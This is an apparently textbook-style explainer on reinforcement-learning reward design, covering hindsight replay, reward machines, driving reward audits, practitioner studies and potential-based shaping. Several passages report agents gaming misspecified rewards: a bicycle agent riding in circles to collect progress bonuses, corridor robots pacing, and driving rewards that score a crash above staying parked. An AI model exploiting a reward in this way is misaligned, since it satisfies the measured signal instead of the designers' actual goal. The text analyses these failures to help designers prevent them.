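A designer can express more with several rewards than with one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) sets a minimum return for each reward and accepts any policy that reaches them all. Applied to the cleaning robot, Miura's numbers give a reward of 1 for sweeping clockwise in room 1 or anticlockwise in room 2, with a discount factor of 0.9. Always sweeping clockwise returns 5.3 and always sweeping anticlockwise returns 4.7, while the two unacceptable policies, which change direction between rooms, return 10 and 0. Requiring a return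 of at least 2 and at most 8 therefore selects exactly the two acceptable policies, without any memory. The upper limit is equivalent to a minimum of −8 on a second reward, the negative of the first. The designer has to supply these limits as well as the rewards, and needs an algorithm that can handle them. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms for several such problems.

Some goals concern what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". If the designer knows a building's layout, they can penalise entering any room with no way back. Those rooms differ between buildings, so no single reward function works in every building. The designer also has to find all of these rooms first, which is much of the exploration the agent would otherwise do.

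### Target states as an input to the policy

A way of stating goals can also be useful because it makes learning easier. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) therefore compares goal languages by the preferences they can express and the computations they support. Markov rewards are easy to compute with, which explains much of their popularity, but an ordinary reward function expresses only one goal. A robot arm that has learned to push a box to one spot needs a new reward function and more training to push it to another.

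In goal-conditioned learning, the policy receives the goal as an input alongside the observation, so one network can handle many goals. A simple test sets the reward, for example −1 for each step at which the state does not match the goal and 0 when it does. This reward is sparse, and an untrained agent may never receive anything but −1.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, found a way to learn from the failures. Their test problem is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. Every action flips one bit, and the agent must turn a random starting row into a random target row within as many steps as there are bits. Suppose that the agent starts at 0000 with the target 1111 and flips the first, third, first and second bits. It ends at 0110, having received −1 at every step. The method then works as follows:

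1. The program stores each step of the episode with the original target, 1111, and its reward.
2. It picks a row that the agent did reach, in the simplest version the last one, 0110.
3. It stores the same steps again as if 0110 had been the target all along, and recalculates the rewards. The final flip now earns 0.
4. It trains the network on a random mixture of original and relabelled steps, then runs another episode with a new target.

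The relabelled steps are accurate records, because the target affects which bits the agent flips but not what a flip does. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose, as Q-learning can.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, with and without hindsight replay. DQN alone solved rows of up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible settings. With hindsight replay, it solved rows of up to 50 bits, which have about a million billion. An agent can visit only a tiny fraction of those settings, so the network must have learned something general about how flips relate to targets. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that methods for visiting more varied states would not help here because there are too many states.

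Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a point in the air. The standard algorithm solved none of these tasks alone, but nearly mastered all three with hindsight replay. Hindsight replay helped even when the target was the same in every episode, although training on varied targets was faster. For lifting, half the training episodes began from a recorded state in which the arm already held the box, so the arm did not learn this task from the yes-or-no reward alone. They later found that training worked without this starting state if some targets lay on the table.

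In the arm experiments, four or eight relabelled copies of each step worked best, each with a target the agent reached later in the same episode. Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, combined the method with AlphaZero, which plans by searching ahead, and found a similar trade-off. The agent struggled to learn from sparse rewards with too few relabelled samples and became unstable with too many.

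The designer still supplies the test for success, including its tolerance, which was 7 centimetres for pushing. The method also needs a rule that finds, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies. This is easy for the arm because the goal is a position, so the rule just returns the object's position. The designer also chooses which targets the agent practises on. A target state describes only the end of an episode, so an arm that knocks over a glass on its way to the target still passes the test.

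### Reward machines and temporal logic

"Fetch coffee, then deliver it to the office" is a goal about order. If the state is only the robot's position, no target state captures it, because the robot stands in the same place whether or not it collected the coffee first. A reward machine supplies the missing memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a small set of machine states, with rules for moving between them when certain events occur and a reward for each move. Their coffee example also forbids stepping on the office decorations:

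| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | Finished | 1 |
| Either | Robot steps on a decoration | Finished | 0 |
| Either | Anything else | No change | 0 |

A robot that goes straight to the office gets no reward, because the machine is still in its first state. The agent learns from the robot's position and the machine state together, and the reward is Markov with respect to that pair. As with the cleaning robot, the fix is to add memory to the state, but here the memory is written out as a diagram.

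The agent can also use the diagram to learn faster. If the robot wanders into the office without coffee, ordinary Q-learning records only that this earned nothing. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method also records what the same step would have earned in every other machine state, including the reward of 1 for entering the office with coffee. By the time the robot first finds the coffee, it may already know the way to the office. Another of their methods learns a separate policy for each move in the diagram. This can be fast but may produce a worse route, because the policy for fetching coffee leads to the nearest coffee machine even when another is closer to the office.

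*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) uses the same office for longer tasks, such as patrolling four locations, collecting mail and coffee in either order, and then going to the office. Its learners, which build a model of the environment, needed fewer steps when they also received the structure of the reward machine.

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot keep an unlimited count. It can express "deliver three coffees" with a few more states, but it cannot express "visit the kitchen exactly as often as the office" if runs can be any length.

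Temporal logic states the same kind of goal as a formula. With F for "at some point from now on" and G for "at every point from now on", the coffee task becomes

F(coffee and F(office)) and G(not decoration)

Toro Icarte and colleagues note that software can translate specifications in several languages into reward machines, so a designer can use whichever form is easier to write. A formula in one of these languages is either true or false of a whole run, whereas a reward machine can also give different rewards for different ways of completing the task. Neither can express the goal of always being able to return, because both refer only to events that actually happen.

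Besides the machine or the formula, the designer supplies a list of relevant events and a labelling function, a program that reports which events have just occurred. In the grid world, this program only has to look up the robot's position. For a real robot with a camera, recognising that it is holding a full cup may be harder than writing the machine. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) removes part of the work by inferring the machine from experience while the agent learns, on tasks that include fetching and delivering coffee. But this inference relies on rewards from the environment, so somebody must still be able to recognise a successful delivery.

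### Instructions in words

People often find it easiest to state a goal as an instruction. The agent can receive the instruction as an input, just as it can receive a target state, but there is no simple test for whether a state matches a sentence. In *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions*, Edwards, Sood and Isbell (2017) trained a network to measure this match. In their maze, the goal was a recording of a person saying "Go to the [color] room", converted into an image of its sound frequencies. One half of the network processed this image and the other half processed a picture of the maze. The reward measured how well the two outputs matched.

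Training required recordings paired with maze pictures of the requested outcome. The network learned to score matching pairs higher than mismatched ones. On 5,000 new pairs, it identified the right instruction for a picture 98.6% of the time, compared with 34% for random guessing. When the goal was a page of sheet music for the agent to play, accuracy was 88.8%, but the set of possible goals was far larger. Each new form of instruction needed its own trained network.

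The designer no longer has to know the room's coordinates, but must supply paired examples and accept that the agent will treat the judge's mistakes as part of the goal. Language-model agents, which get most of their tasks in words, also need a judge, so their developers build graders. A short instruction also omits most of what the speaker wants. "Go to the blue room" includes no deadline and no warning about the furniture, so the designer has to build any such requirements that matter into the judge.

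## Writing a reward function by hand

Even when a reward function can capture a task, the designer still has to work out its numerical values. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car wants to arrive quickly, safely, comfortably and legally, and the designer has to turn these goals into a formula that a computer can evaluate several times a second.

### Choose, weight, add, train, adjust

Most designers list the attributes they want to measure, give each one a weight and add up the results. The team behind CARLA, a driving simulator that many researchers use, trained a car with this reward at each step:

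reward = 1 × progress (metres) + 0.05 × change in speed (km/h) − 0.00002 × change in collision damage − 2 × change in overlap with the pavement − 2 × change in overlap with the other lane

Damage runs from 0 to 1, and each overlap is a proportion of the car.

According to Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the designer usually then trains the agent, watches it and revises the environment, particularly the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

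Designers fall back on this loop partly because the attributes come in different units, and the task doesn't determine how many metres of progress make up for one scraped door. Even a single attribute can be hard to define. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway to the destination with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Both make the same average progress, but the researchers would much rather commute in the second.

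Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money, so that the attributes can be added without weights. Some prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death in 2020. Others are harder to set, such as the price of a passenger's fright when the car brakes late. Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a driving agent this way.

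### What driving researchers rewarded

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, and studied ten of them closely, mostly with help from the papers' authors. Thirteen of the 19 clearly rewarded the agent for following rules of thumb for good driving, as well as for the outcomes of good driving. They gave points for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight, and took points away for changing lanes.

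Each heuristic is usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. In one racing game, the designers noticed that their car took poor lines through the bends because their reward kept it in the middle of the track. Knox condenses the standard textbook advice into the rule "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

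A designer can test a reward function without training anything, by adding up what it would pay for a few imagined drives. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone would choose the parked car. Nine of the ten closely studied reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven gave the crash the higher return. Four of the nine show how this happens:

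| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in CARLA, with the reward above | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Motorway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the CARLA reward, the car earns 500 points for 500 metres of progress and loses only 0.00002 points for a crash that wrecks it, plus 2 for leaving the lane. The motorway reward has a larger crash penalty of 10 points, but the car earns hundreds for speed before it hits anything. In the third row, the crash penalty is 50 points. Before it crashes, the car collects 225 points for keeping its distance from other vehicles, while a parked car loses thousands for not travelling at the desired speed.

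These totals depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, which Knox and colleagues list so that readers can change them. No plausible assumption would reverse the order for the CARLA reward.

### How many successful trips make up for a crash

Only two of the nine rewards passed that comparison, which is an easy one. A harder test measures how much risk a reward function makes acceptable. The continuity condition from the reward hypothesis implies that some gamble between arriving safely and crashing is exactly as good as staying parked. The indifference point, p, is the probability of arriving safely in that gamble.

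Suppose a parked car gets 0, a successful trip 10 and a crash −100. Then

p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−100) = 0

so p = 10/11, or ten successful trips for each crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 10.5 trip lengths per crash, which is 105 km. A policy that crashes every 110 km would therefore score better than leaving the car in the garage.

A designer who wants at least 100,000 km between crashes can work backwards to find the penalty. That distance is 10,000 trip lengths, and the trip that ends in a crash covers half of one, so 9,999.5 successful trips have to balance one crash. With 10 points per success, the penalty must be 99,995, or about 100,000. Few people would guess that it has to be so large, because −100 already looks severe without the calculation.

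For the junction task in the table, the equation gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres, so the break-even distance is 0.11 km. The strictest of the nine rewards, from a task where a car drives through a crowd, breaks even at 1.02 km per crash.

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with American crash statistics. They took the crash rate of 16- and 17-year-old drivers and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. A car that crashed at 2,000 times this estimated rate would be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards.

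The comparison is rough because junctions and crowds are more dangerous per kilometre than ordinary roads, and because one of the nine rewards was for a video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should hold to real-world standards. A crash after every five crossings is still unacceptable by any measure.

### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from learning?

Researchers chose these small penalties because a beginner crashes constantly. With a penalty of 100,000, the agent may correctly learn that, at its current skill, it does better to stay parked, and then it never gets the practice it needs.

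Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or add explicit, temporary help, such as a crash penalty that starts small and rises to its true value as the agent improves. They also point out that a lenient penalty solves the problem only for a driver of a particular skill. As the agent improves, it needs a different penalty to discourage crashes without discouraging driving, but the definition of the task should stay fixed.

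This is right about what the reward should ultimately specify. It is less convincing as evidence that the training would work, since Knox and colleagues did not test the training and list it as future work.

Learning algorithms can also shrink large penalties. Some clip rewards to a fixed range to keep training stable, which Knox lists among the traps for designers. If the range is −1 to 1, a success worth 10 and a crash worth −100,000 become 1 and −1, so the agent breaks even at one crash per success instead of one per 10,000 successes.

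Discounting has a similar effect. Many driving simulators use steps of a tenth of a second. At that rate, with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 23 seconds away loses 90% of its weight, and one a minute away counts for about 0.2% of its full value. Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that ends, and treating the algorithm's discount factor as a separate training setting. The returns in the table are therefore undiscounted.

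### Eight checks

The two comparisons are among the eight sanity checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. A reward function that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

1. Unsafe shaping: the reward includes hints about how to behave, and the designer has no good argument that they leave the task unchanged.
2. Wrong preferences: people agree that one run is better than another, but the reward function ranks them the other way.
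3. Wrong risk tolerance: the indifference point allows more risk than people accept.
4. Loopholes: trained agents show a pattern of bad behaviour that the reward encourages.
5. Missing attributes: the reward omits something people care about, such as passengers' comfort.
6. Redundant attributes: two terms count the same outcome, as when a crash penalty and a repair bill both charge for the dented bumper.
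7. Trial-and-error design: the designer changed the reward to make an agent perform better.
8. Incomplete description: the paper leaves out the reward function, the discount factor, the ending conditions or the length of a step. Only one of the ten closely studied papers gave them all.

Engineers tune most things by trial and error, but Knox and colleagues object to using it to change the definition of a problem to suit one candidate solution. They accept it for separate shaping rewards, and when watching an agent teaches the designer something new about what people want. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error, but nobody had measured its consequences.

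### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues took their measurements in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps without hunger.

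The reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 sets of numbers with Q-learning, then changed one training setting and tried them all again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, so how well a set ranked depended on the training setting. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlations between settings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12.

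One reward function gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With this reward, the agent spent at least four times as many steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 as at 0.99. The choice of algorithm mattered as much: with one of the 107 reward functions that people had written, the agent spent 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes using DDQN, a variant of the DQN algorithm, and 107 steps using A2C, another standard algorithm.

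A team that tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then tests a rival algorithm on the same reward gives itself an advantage, possibly without knowing it. This can make comparisons between algorithms less trustworthy.

Booth and colleagues tested whether people do this by giving 30 practitioners an hour each to train the best agent they could in the same grid world. The participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. They tried four rewards on average, and almost every participant added hints, although every available algorithm could learn the task from the plain metric.

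Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning they had abandoned a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

The 68% probably overstates the problem. A gap of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of four steps per 200-step episode, was enough to count, and it had to appear with only one of the three algorithms. The participants also had good reason to fit the reward to their own algorithm, because they were competing for a $10 bonus and the judges trained each agent with the algorithm its designer had submitted.

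### Scoring steps when the agent adds them up

The bonus doesn't excuse writing a reward whose optimal policy fails at the task. Booth and colleagues computed the optimal policy for each of the 30 participants' rewards. With food and water in opposite corners, 16 of these policies (53%) failed, so even a perfect learner would have failed with those rewards. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid.

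The participants talked aloud as they worked, which revealed a likely cause. Most of them (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both.

As a ranking of moments, this is hard to fault. But the agent maximises a sum, and the best policy for these numbers is to stand at the water and drink for ever. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the grid this participant used. A successful round trip consists of roughly

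- nine hungry steps to the food, at 0.3 each: 2.7
- ten steps of eating before thirst returns, at 1 each: 10
- nine hungry and thirsty steps back to the water, at −1 each: −9

The trip's total reward is 3.7 over 28 steps, while drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4. Many trips would earn less than 3.7, because the agent will more likely than not get thirsty on the way to the food. If the food were three steps away, the same calculation would give about 7.9 over 16 steps, compared with 4.8 for drinking, so the trip would be the better choice. The same reward function can therefore work in one layout and fail in another.

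Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them noticed that any positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty encourages the agent to stay at the water.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the same kind of error in rewards learned from human feedback, which can encode how to reach a goal instead of the goal itself. Water in the grid world is a means of this kind, since it matters only because it lets the agent eat. The paper also cites a case in which treating people's feedback as immediate reward encouraged an agent to remain in worthless states.

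Knox advises designers to choose rewards whose sum has an obvious meaning. If an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal, the return is minus the time taken. If it receives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the average return is the probability of winning. A designer can tell what the task is from either total, but not from four numbers that describe how good each moment feels.

A gridworld is a good place to show that this error happens. The task is small enough to compute the best policy exactly, so the learning algorithm can't be the cause of a bad result, and the true metric is known. Designing the reward is also about as easy as reward design gets, with four numbers to choose.

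The study is much weaker evidence of how often engineers make the error at work. All 30 participants worked on the same puzzle for an hour. Seven were undergraduates, and passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify as an expert. A team with months to work might notice that a car never leaves the petrol station, but it would also have more attributes to balance and no agreed metric to check them against.

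Booth and colleagues, like Devidze, recommend keeping the reward that defines the task separate from the one used in training. Knox adds that plotting the totals of both during training lets designers see problems, because the total training reward may keep rising while the total task reward falls.

### Scoring a reward against people's rankings

Comparing a crash with a parked car gives a yes-or-no answer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended the idea to a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of runs, the reward function ranks the same pairs by return, and the score measures how well the two agree:

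score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means a complete reversal.

A reward function might give 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option, a car that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, then averages 4. The reward function ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs of options, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

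The same reward would score a perfect 1 if the gamble were left out. The score reflects only disagreements over the runs included, and it counts them all equally, whether they concern a late arrival or a one-in-ten chance of a crash. A designer should therefore also run the indifference test.

Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied runs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 runs closely tracked scores from 1,200. They also prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the score unchanged, as does potential-based shaping if the runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

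In their first user study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Looking at the rewards alone, participants picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. With the score, they did so 93% of the time, and with the score and a chart of the rankings, 95%. They also found the work less demanding. They seemed to finish faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times excluded the time needed to rank the runs.

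The "expert" ranking in this study came from the task metric, which also determined the right answers. The result therefore shows that, when the ranking is correct, the score predicts which reward will train better. It doesn't show how well the score predicts this when a real expert ranks runs inconsistently.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task that used human judgements. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and chosen the better landing in each. All participants saw the returns their weights gave to the clips, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

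That difference is statistically significant, but the groups are tiny. The average and spread reported for the group of five would result if one participant's reward always worked and the other four never did. Participants also made almost as many adjustments with the score (44 on average) as without it (50). Agents trained with the simulator's standard reward landed every time, so even with help, most participants wrote rewards that did worse than the existing one.

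Because tuning was still laborious, Muslimani and colleagues also had a program find the weights, using a smooth version of the score that an optimiser can improve step by step. The program used the same 148 judgements, and agents trained on its rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time. The usual method of learning from comparisons reached 50%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Asking for the weights

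If people are better at comparing outcomes than at choosing numbers, a designer can ask for comparisons from the start. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* describes one way to do this. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time". The designer then chooses measurable variables for the objectives and finds the weights through questions about hypothetical trips.

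For example, would a passenger rather arrive in 20 minutes with four hard stops, or in 25 minutes with none? The answer shows whether the passenger would accept more or less than 1.25 extra minutes to avoid each hard stop. Each further question halves the remaining range, so with only two variables, ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. If the weighted sum is the right form, each answer rules out some weights without contradicting earlier answers.

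The framework also removes redundant terms by measuring causes instead of their effects. If hard braking were the only source of both discomfort and brake wear, one measurement of braking could replace separate measurements of the two. This saves effort, but it conflicts with the advice to reward outcomes, because a car that avoids hard braking may avoid it even when it ought to stop.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested a similar approach on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway driving. Language models propose the variables, and the program generates pairs of outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown versus more cases under looser rules. The pairs differ in at most two variables, which makes them easier to judge, and the program picks those for which the remaining candidate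 weights give the most conflicting rankings. Designers can therefore get the reward without training an agent or trying a bad policy on patients.

The resulting rewards matched or beat those from methods that compare real runs, as measured by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. But in these experiments, a formula or a language model answered the questions. People may find it much harder to say how many extra days of lockdown one critical case is worth, or to give the same answer twice.

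## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the task

With a sparse reward, the corridor robot learns nothing until it reaches the goal by chance. Designers therefore add shaping rewards for progress, which the robot receives long before it reaches the goal.

### How progress bonuses create loops

Suppose the designer pays the robot in the five-cell corridor 1 point for each step towards the goal and charges nothing for stepping back. Walking straight to the goal returns the original 9.70 plus 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ ≈ 3.94 in bonuses, or about 13.6. A robot that paces between cells 0 and 1 forever collects a bonus on every second step:

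1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

The robot will therefore learn to pace, as it would with the halfway bonus at cell 2.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem with a simulated bicycle. The agent had to balance and then ride to a goal. It sensed how far the bicycle was leaning, how far the handlebars were turned and how fast both were changing, and it could turn the handlebars or shift its weight. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish article on the balancing part, Randløv (1998) reports that the agent fell about 500 times before it learned to balance.

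To get the agent to ride to the goal, the researchers first rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each circle added to its total reward because it lost no points while riding away from the goal.

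The same problem occurs with modern algorithms. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross small grids with PPO, a standard algorithm. One version gave a bonus for every reduction in the distance to the goal and no penalty for increases. In 20 training runs with this version, no agent learned the task. Agents collected 11.0 to 11.5 points in bonuses in an episode that ran out of time, while the reward for reaching the goal was at most 1.

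Giving each bonus only once prevents the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time milestone bonus can still change which behaviour is best. A two-step detour in the corridor loses the robot about 0.19 points, so a single bonus of 1 in a side room next to the route would make the detour worthwhile, even if the room had nothing to do with the task.

### The potential-based form

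Subtracting 1 point for each step back almost fixes the corridor's rewards. Pacing then earns a net bonus of about 0.50 instead of 50.3. The total stays above zero because each penalty comes one step after the bonus it offsets and is therefore discounted slightly more.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found the exact correction. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, usually higher for states nearer the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives the ordinary reward plus

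F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks, and that no other added reward for moves between states does so in every environment.

The first half follows from adding up the shaping rewards along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

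The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. This is called a telescoping sum. After T steps, only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends and the potential stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero. If the run ends in a state with potential 0, the first term is also zero. Either way, the shaping adds −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

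In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so cells 0 to 4 have potentials −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0.

| Move | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Cell 0 to cell 1 | 0.99 × (−3) + 4 = 1.03 |
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01 |
| Cell 3 to the goal | 0.99 × 0 + 1 = 1.00 |
| Cell 1 back to cell 0 | 0.99 × (−4) + 3 = −0.96 |

Walking to the goal earns 1.03 + 0.99 × 1.02 + 0.99² × 1.01 + 0.99³ × 1.00 = 4 in shaping rewards. Pacing earns 1.03 − 0.99 × 0.96 = 0.0796 on each round trip. Repeated forever, this comes to 0.0796/(1 − 0.99²), which is also 4. The totals are therefore 13.7 for walking and 4 for pacing, and the difference of 9.7 is the same as without shaping.

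The second half of the theorem implies only that a bonus that is not a difference in potential would make a bad policy optimal in some environment. It may be harmless in the designer's own environment. For example, the bonus of 1 per forward step would do no damage in a corridor where the robot could not turn back. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews several newer forms of reward shaping that are safe under extra assumptions. One of them, ADOPS, uses the agent's own estimates of future reward to correct any bonus that would make a worse action look better.

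### What happens when an episode ends

The proof depends on the potential of the terminal state. Suppose the designer subtracts 20 from every potential in the corridor, including the goal's. The potential is now −24 in cell 0 and −20 at the goal. A robot that walks to the goal gains 24 − 0.99⁴ × 20 ≈ 4.8 from shaping, for a total of about 14.5. A robot that paces forever never reaches a terminal state, so it gains 24 from shaping and does better. Setting the potential of every terminal state to 0 fixes this, because both robots then gain 24 from shaping.

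Time limits leave a smaller gap. When a time limit ends an episode in an ordinary state, that state keeps its potential, so the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the agent stopped. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids had a limit of 324 steps, so at most 4% of the largest potential remained. With a limit of 10 steps in the corridor, about 90% of the potential would remain, and a robot stopped in cell 2 would score 1.8 points more than one stopped in cell 0.

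Setting terminal potentials to 0 can reward the robot for failing. If the corridor had a pit next to cell 0 that ended the episode, falling in would earn a shaping reward of 4, because the robot would go from a potential of −4 to 0. Every other policy gains at least as much from shaping in total, so the pit is never the best choice. But the robot gets the whole reward in one step, so it may discover the pit's reward first when it starts learning.

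### The same hint as a starting estimate

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that better starting estimates help Q-learning in the same way as shaping rewards. Suppose one learner receives shaping rewards and starts all its estimates at 0, while another receives no shaping rewards but starts its estimates for each state at that state's potential. Given the same experiences, both learners change their estimates by the same amounts.

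The robot's first step shows why. Q-learning adjusts an estimate in proportion to its error, which is the reward plus 0.99 times the best estimate in the new cell, minus the old estimate. The shaped learner gets a reward of 1.03 for stepping from cell 0 to cell 1 and starts with estimates of 0, so its error is 1.03 + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 1.03. The other learner gets no reward for the step but starts with estimates of −4 in cell 0 and −3 in cell 1, so its error is 0 + 0.99 × (−3) − (−4) = 1.03. The two learners' estimates always differ by Φ, which is the same for every action in a state, so both learners choose alike under epsilon-greedy and most other common rules.

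Wiewiora concludes that a designer with a table of states should set the starting estimates instead of shaping the rewards. Shaping remains useful when there are too many states for a table. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the two methods are equivalent for neural networks, where adjusting one estimate also changes others.

The equivalence also suggests that the best return achievable from each state is a good potential. In the corridor, these values are 9.70, 9.80, 9.90 and 10 for cells 0 to 3. If the designer uses them as potentials, each forward step brings a total reward of 0, including the last, where the 10 points for the goal cancel the loss of potential. Each step back brings about −0.2. The robot could then choose correctly by looking only one step ahead, but a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task.

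Most designers have to approximate the ideal potential. Klassen describes how Ng, Harada and Russell did this for a grid where each move went as intended 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They based the potential on an estimate of the number of steps remaining, which they calculated by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8. In another grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. Both potentials substantially reduced learning time.

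### A safe potential can still slow learning

The theorem is about how finished policies rank. It does not cover how quickly an agent will find a good one or how it will behave while learning.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this with two potentials on 9 × 9 grids. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap separated the agent from the goal. The other task replaced the lava with a wall. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest open path. The agent had no memory and saw only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around it. The table gives the average success rate after training, over ten runs per setting.

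| Potential | Lava, 7 × 7 view | Lava, 5 × 5 view | Wall, 7 × 7 view | Wall, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 71% | 100% | 96% |
| Straight line | 61% | 71% | 97% | 93% |
| Shortest path | 93% | 89% | 98% | 68% |

The shortest-path potential sped up learning on the lava task, where unshaped agents mostly failed because they could not find the gap. The evidence for this speedup is borderline with the larger view and stronger with the smaller one. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit on lava, probably because it pointed the agent at the barrier instead of the gap. On the wall task with the smaller view, the straight-line potential made learning significantly slower than no shaping.

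The straight-line potential also led to more deaths early in training. With the larger view, 53% of early episodes ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forwards earned only about 0.12. In a simulator, these failures only waste time, but they might destroy a physical robot.

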